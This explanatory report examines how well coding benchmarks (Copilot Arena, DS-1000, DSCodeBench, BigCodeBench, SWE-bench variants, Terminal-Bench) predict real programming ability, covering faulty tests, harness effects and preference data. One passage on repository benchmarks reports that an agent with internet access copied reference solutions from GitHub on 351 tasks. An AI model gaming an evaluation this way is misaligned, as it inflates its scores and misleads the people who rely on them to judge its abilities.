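BigCodeBench's problems require libraries, while LiveCodeBench's need no third-party packages. In Copilot Arena, both had at most a small positive correlation with developers' choices. If leaving out libraries were the main reason that benchmarks disagree with developers, BigCodeBench should have done clearly better than LiveCodeBench.

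Zhuo and colleagues attribute the 0.43 to BigCodeBench's restriction to Python. Copilot Arena's data cast some doubt on this. Chi and colleagues compared each model's win rates against the others across languages and types of program. Switching from Python to other languages substantially changed 6 of the 90 possible win rates, while switching from algorithm problems to website and server code changed 28. The type of program may matter more than the language. Web design made up 36% of the requests in BigCodeArena, and a set of Python functions would cover little of that.

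### How much ten models can tell us

These correlations are very uncertain. With ten models, the 95% interval is about −0.57 to 0.69 for the correlation of 0.10, −0.02 to 0.90 for 0.62, and −0.27 to 0.83 for BigCodeBench's 0.43 (approximate calculations for this report). Some comparisons had only eight or nine models in common, which makes them even less certain. On these data, library benchmarks could predict preference fairly well or not at all.

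The models in Copilot Arena were also close together, so range restriction probably lowered the correlations. Chi and colleagues gave each model a strength, β, and estimated the chance that model i beats model j as

p = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

The most popular model, from DeepSeek, had a strength (β) of 0.07, and the least popular, GPT-4o mini, had −0.15. With these strengths, developers would choose the DeepSeek model over GPT-4o mini only 55% of the time. Five models in the middle had strengths between −0.04 and −0.07, so their order is close to arbitrary.

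The differences are small partly because people chose the top completion 86% of the time. The software showed the two models' completions in random order, so this habit didn't favour any model, but it meant that most votes depended more on position than on the code. Users took a median of six seconds to accept the top completion, which suggests that they read it, though they may often have skipped the other one if the first looked good enough.

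BigCodeArena's voters seem more careful. Two experienced programmers judged 470 of the conversations again without seeing the original votes. They agreed with those votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%).

### Whether preference is a good outcome

Reliable votes can still be a poor guide to productivity. In the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, participants accepted 5% of autocomplete suggestions from CodeLlama 34B and 9% from the 7B model. Yet across autocomplete and chat, people with the 34B model finished tasks 74 seconds faster on average than people with the 7B model. Some complained that the 34B model's suggestions ignored code they had already written, and others that its chat answers were slow. But the suggestions they accepted from it were more likely to still be in their code a minute later, so what people keep may be a better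 signal of productivity than what they accept.

Surveys have a similar problem. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) found that developers at one company were very satisfied with their coding assistants but reported only modest time savings. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, found that studies of perceived productivity gave more positive results than studies that measured productivity objectively.

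User preferences capture some things that tests leave out. One BigCodeArena user asked for an event-planning app, checked that the form worked, then complained that it looked boring and asked for more colour and emojis. A model that responded well deserved the user's vote, even though no hidden test would have measured this. Such preferences matter to a company that sells a coding assistant because they affect whether people keep using it, but they matter less to a manager who wants to know how much sooner a project will finish.

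A better test of whether library tasks improve a benchmark's predictions would use models that rank differently on tasks with and without libraries. Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral Small 3.1 are one such pair, since Claude led on Code2Bench's standalone tasks but not on its library tasks. Researchers could randomly assign programmers to one model or the other for work that uses libraries. The two groups should take about the same time if the library scores predict better, and the group with Claude should be faster if the standalone scores do.

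Such an experiment would need roughly 400 programmers per model to detect an 8% difference in speed, if completion times varied as much as they did in Mozannar and colleagues' study, which had 25 to 35 per model.

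## Are library and repository benchmarks more valid?

Library and repository benchmarks include work that HumanEval leaves out, so they have better content validity as measures of everyday programming, but their scores are not necessarily more accurate. Audits published in 2026 found unclear instructions or faulty tests in many of their tasks, and a model's failures are harder to diagnose on realistic tasks than on short ones.

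### Questions from Stack Overflow

*DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) is an early library benchmark with 1,000 problems for seven Python data-science libraries, including NumPy, pandas and TensorFlow. Lai and colleagues took 451 questions from Stack Overflow and wrote variations on them.

DS-1000 checks both the text and the output of the answer for about a fifth of its problems. For example, it can reject a solution that uses a `for` loop when the user wanted a fast NumPy operation. Checking both tests library use more directly than checking output alone.

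The problems average only 1.6 tests each, but a manual check of 2,800 answers found few marking errors: 1.8% of the answers that passed were wrong, and 0.5% of those that failed were right. All these answers came from one version of Codex and covered 70 problems, so the check doesn't establish how accurately the tests would mark a stronger model's more unusual solutions.

Including libraries doesn't protect a benchmark from memorisation either. Codex solved 72.5% of a sample of NumPy exercises that programmers had copied thousands of times on GitHub. When Lai and colleagues changed the required output without making the exercises harder, for example by replacing "max" with "min", Codex solved 23.6%. This is why more than half of DS-1000's problems differ from the original questions.

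### The same field, a different test

Ouyang, Huang and colleagues (*DSCodeBench*, 2026) criticised DS-1000 for its short solutions, few tests and untidy problem descriptions. They built a replacement from GitHub code, with 1,000 problems for ten data-science libraries. Its solutions average 22.5 lines, compared with 3.6 in DS-1000, and each problem has 200 tests by default.

A language model drafted the descriptions and wrote scripts to generate the test inputs, and four of the researchers then edited the results. The descriptions outline the reference solution step by step. For example, one problem requires a PyTorch function that measures how well two sets of data match, and its description specifies normalising both inputs and then calculating their dot products using a particular notation. This detail prevents misunderstandings, but a developer who could write such an outline would already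 have made most of the decisions. The test scripts also use only inputs that the reference solution can process without an error, so even 200 tests barely check how the code handles invalid data.

Ouyang and colleagues ran ten models on both benchmarks. The table shows pass@1 for six of them.

| Model | DS-1000 | DSCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 45.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 41.9% | 22.9% |
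| GPT-3.5-turbo | 37.4% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 17.2% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 13.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.5% | 11.6% |

On DS-1000, DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model scored lower than a much smaller DeepSeek model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored only 0.5%. Ouyang and colleagues attribute these results to DS-1000's format, which requires code that fits into a gap in an existing program. Models often returned nothing or code that didn't fit. The Qwen model's score is therefore weak evidence of how well it can use pandas.

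DSCodeBench has odd results too. None of the seven open models solved more than about 4 of its 112 SciPy problems, while GPT-3.5-turbo solved about 35. Yet on NumPy, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 33.6% and GPT-3.5-turbo 22.6%. A shared problem with formatting or installation seems a more likely cause of the low SciPy scores than all seven models being so weak at SciPy.

The two benchmarks still rank the ten models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (calculated for this report). Since the models range from a very small one to GPT-4o, most reasonable tests would probably produce a high correlation.

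### What libraries add to the cost

DS-1000 runs on Python 3.7.10 with the newest library releases that support that version, so code that uses a more recent function, such as NumPy's `unique_values`, would fail even if it works with current releases.

Upgrading the environment can create other errors. *Who Broke Me?* (2026), a study of projects that break after a library upgrade, notes that a deliberate change in a library can invalidate tests written for its old behaviour. So someone has to recheck the reference answers and tests after an upgrade. Building the problems is also slow. DS-1000 took five people about 1,200 hours, and *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a benchmark of differences between library versions, took about 350 hours.

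DS-1000 and DSCodeBench cover only data science, so they don't measure how well models use Django or pytest, even though pytest was the third-party package that agents imported most often in the Python pull requests Twist and Zhang studied. A company that builds websites may learn no more from DSCodeBench than from a standalone test.

BigCodeBench covers more fields. Its 1,140 tasks use over 100 popular Python libraries, according to *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026). Ouyang and colleagues count 62 libraries, probably because they leave out the standard library.

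Estimates of how many BigCodeBench tasks are faulty range from 2% to 57%. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) removed 26 tasks, or 2%, because the reference solutions failed the benchmark's own tests. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) excluded 6.1% for unclear requests or faulty tests. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used language models to review every task and flagged 57%.

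The 57% figure is much higher partly because it includes minor ambiguities and tests that are too easy to pass. The reviewers were also mostly language models, although every proposed new test had to accept the reference solution. Even so, some of the faults they found are clear:

- One task requires a list of dates that includes both the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January, that makes ten dates, but the test expects nine.
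- Another test demands three files with the same name in one folder, which is impossible.
- A chart test accepts only whole-number positions on an axis, but recent versions of matplotlib use decimals by default, so it can reject a correct chart.

Only the chart fault comes from a third-party library. The other two could appear in a standalone test, and some MBPP problems had similarly unclear descriptions. But libraries add ways for a test to go wrong, and some of these faults appear only after the benchmark is released.

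Faulty tasks don't always change a ranking much. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* removed them from DS-1000, ODEX and BigCodeBench and found almost the same order of models in two of its three analyses, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, compared with 0.88 in the third. These analyses measured how well software caught, prevented or repaired invented library calls, so they are only indirect evidence about ordinary pass rates.

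### What repository benchmarks claim to measure

The companies with the strongest models now mostly report tests of coding agents. Berndt and colleagues collected the coding benchmarks from the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. None of the nine they found tests standalone functions. Most use existing software projects, while others involve command-line tasks or building a web application from a description. Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appeared in all three reports.

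Berndt and colleagues could analyse what eight of the nine benchmarks claim to measure. Only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual state the ability they test. For the other six, the auditors had to infer it from the tasks, using labels such as "bug fixing capability". Seven of the eight report the share of tasks passed, and two of those seven also use rubrics to judge qualities such as maintainability.

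Unless a benchmark's creators state which ability it measures, nobody can check whether its tasks cover that ability. CodeEval does better here, since Brahman and Mahoor say it measures foundational semantics. The audit does not show that any of the nine benchmarks is invalid. Berndt and colleagues read what each benchmark's creators had published and did not examine how those creators had validated their tests.

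### Correct fixes that fail

SWE-bench's hidden tests come from the human developers' fixes, so they can depend on choices that the task description doesn't mention. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description. A model can fix the problem properly and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

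OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because the company's o3 model often failed them. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is seriously faulty.

OpenAI says these faults make a task extremely difficult or impossible for even the best model. Yet the best model scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only about 15 and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Some of the faults may have been less serious than the engineers thought, or the model may have guessed what the tests required. It may also have seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some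 original fixes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review, checked by a researcher, identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the files that control grading, for example to limit which tests run, so the 66% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the old results were wrong.

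Other repairs clearly changed the results. In one task, agents had to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions led them to report `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`. No model configuration had passed the old version. After Dan and colleagues added the missing detail, five systems passed. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks on the repaired benchmark, so the old failures are not a reliable measure of current models' limits.

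Faults can also raise scores. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a study of the original SWE-bench in which the issue text leaked the solution in 32.67% of cases and solutions passed under weak tests in 31.08%. The newer audits don't support such high figures for SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues identify leaked solutions as the main fault in 22 of the 731 tasks (3%) and insufficient tests in 34 (5%). In 9.4% of tasks, weak tests were the fault OpenAI's engineers named most often. The two benchmarks differ, so these results don't refute the older study, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to repository benchmarks in general.

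An agent with internet access can also look up the answer. During the repair work, one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. It solved only 237 of those tasks after the team blocked GitHub. A model that writes one function without any tools can't look anything up, though it may have memorised the answer.

### The software around the model

Gorinova and colleagues also argue against crediting an agent's score to the model alone. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and runs its commands. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% with one harness and 79.8% with another. A company that compares two models using different harnesses may therefore choose the wrong model.

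The effect was smaller when Dan and colleagues ran three models with the same three harnesses:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Hard tasks solved, out of 51 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 43–44 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 41–45 |
| Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% | 21–32 |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were so close to 100% that a better harness could hardly raise their scores. Inkling had more room to improve, and its score varied by 7.5 points. The 22-point range on Terminal-Bench probably overstates what an ordinary user would see, because the entries came from different organisations, some of which may have tuned their harnesses for that benchmark. But Inkling's results still show that the harness can matter. A standalone test usually involves much less software, although Command R+'s results on CodeEval suggest that even a simple setup can distort a score.

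The harness's effect belongs in the score when someone is choosing a complete coding agent, because the harness is part of the product, but it is noise for someone who wants to know how much better a new model is.

### One failure, four possible causes

An invented repository task shows what a pass rate can hide. A weather project reports the wrong spread for its temperature readings, and the model has to fix it using the sample standard deviation. The project records missing readings as −999, and a helper function in another file removes them. The hidden test uses the readings 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7, 9 and −999, and expects 2.138.

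Here are four ways to fail:

| What the model does | Result | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removes −999, but its loop stops one reading early | 1.512 | Logic error |
| Removes −999 and calls `np.std` without `ddof=1` | 2.0 | Wrong API call |
| Uses the right formula but never finds the helper | 334.673 | Missing context |
| Calculates 2.138, but the test imports a function name that the task never gave | Import error | Faulty test |

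Each of the four counts as one failed task, but they need different responses. More training on plain Python might fix the loop, and NumPy's documentation could supply the missing argument. A better search tool might find the helper. Changing the model because of the faulty test would be a mistake.

A standalone problem that supplies clean readings needs neither NumPy nor the helper, which removes two of these causes. If the test is sound, a wrong answer is then much stronger evidence of a flaw in the model's logic. But such a problem can't test whether the model would find the helper in a real project, which may be where it most often fails. A more realistic task covers more of the work but also adds possible reasons for failure.

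A researcher could recover much of the lost information by running several versions of a task. One version could include the helper in the prompt, and another could mention `ddof=1`. If the model succeeds only with the helper in the prompt, missing context probably caused the original failure. Gorinova and colleagues similarly recommend testing parts of an agent separately as well as reporting its overall score.

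Failed attempts can also reveal faulty tasks. Dan and colleagues had a language model examine each agent's actions, code and test results and decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. The model flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that a review of the instructions and tests had missed. Some faults became apparent only when a capable agent wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it. Checking the flags from both reviews still took 23 engineers 404 hours. Few benchmark users could spend that much time on it, and a benchmark of short functions would need much less checking.

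### Where standalone tests survive

HumanEval no longer separates the best models, but researchers still use it and its variants for small models and for base models.

*No Second Run* (2026), a November report on a 30-billion-parameter model, tests the base version on HumanEval, EvalPlus and MultiPL-E. It estimates pass@1 by averaging the results of four answers per problem. A July study, *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026), uses HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench with five open models of 6.7 to 27 billion parameters.

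Base models continue text and may not follow a request. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which developed a small search model, says that evaluating a base model requires tests that don't depend on instructions. HumanEval suits base models because each prompt is the beginning of a Python function, which the model only has to continue. Resolving a SWE-bench issue usually requires following instructions and using tools, which a base model hasn't learned to do reliably.

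Standalone tests also take little compute to repeat. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* compares many versions of its prompts, which required 57,000 generated answers. Running an agent in a full project that many times would take far more compute.

Even for base models, the format can affect the result. For Google's Gemma 4, *No Second Run* tries several prompts and settings and reports the highest score on each benchmark, because the results vary so much. This avoids penalising Gemma for a bad prompt, but may also give it an advantage over models tested with only one setup.

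Small models can also score near the maximum. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) tests open models on HumanEval problems translated into Indian languages. Seven of the ten reported scores are above 90%, and the highest is 99.7%. Scores on translated MBPP problems range from 79% to 88%, which leaves more room for improvement, but the models still score close together.

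RepoBench can be a better choice than HumanEval for testing a base model. It was the better predictor in the study by Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, and like HumanEval it only asks a model to continue code, though it also supplies other files from the project. A laboratory can therefore test a base model's use of project context without first training it to follow instructions or operate tools.
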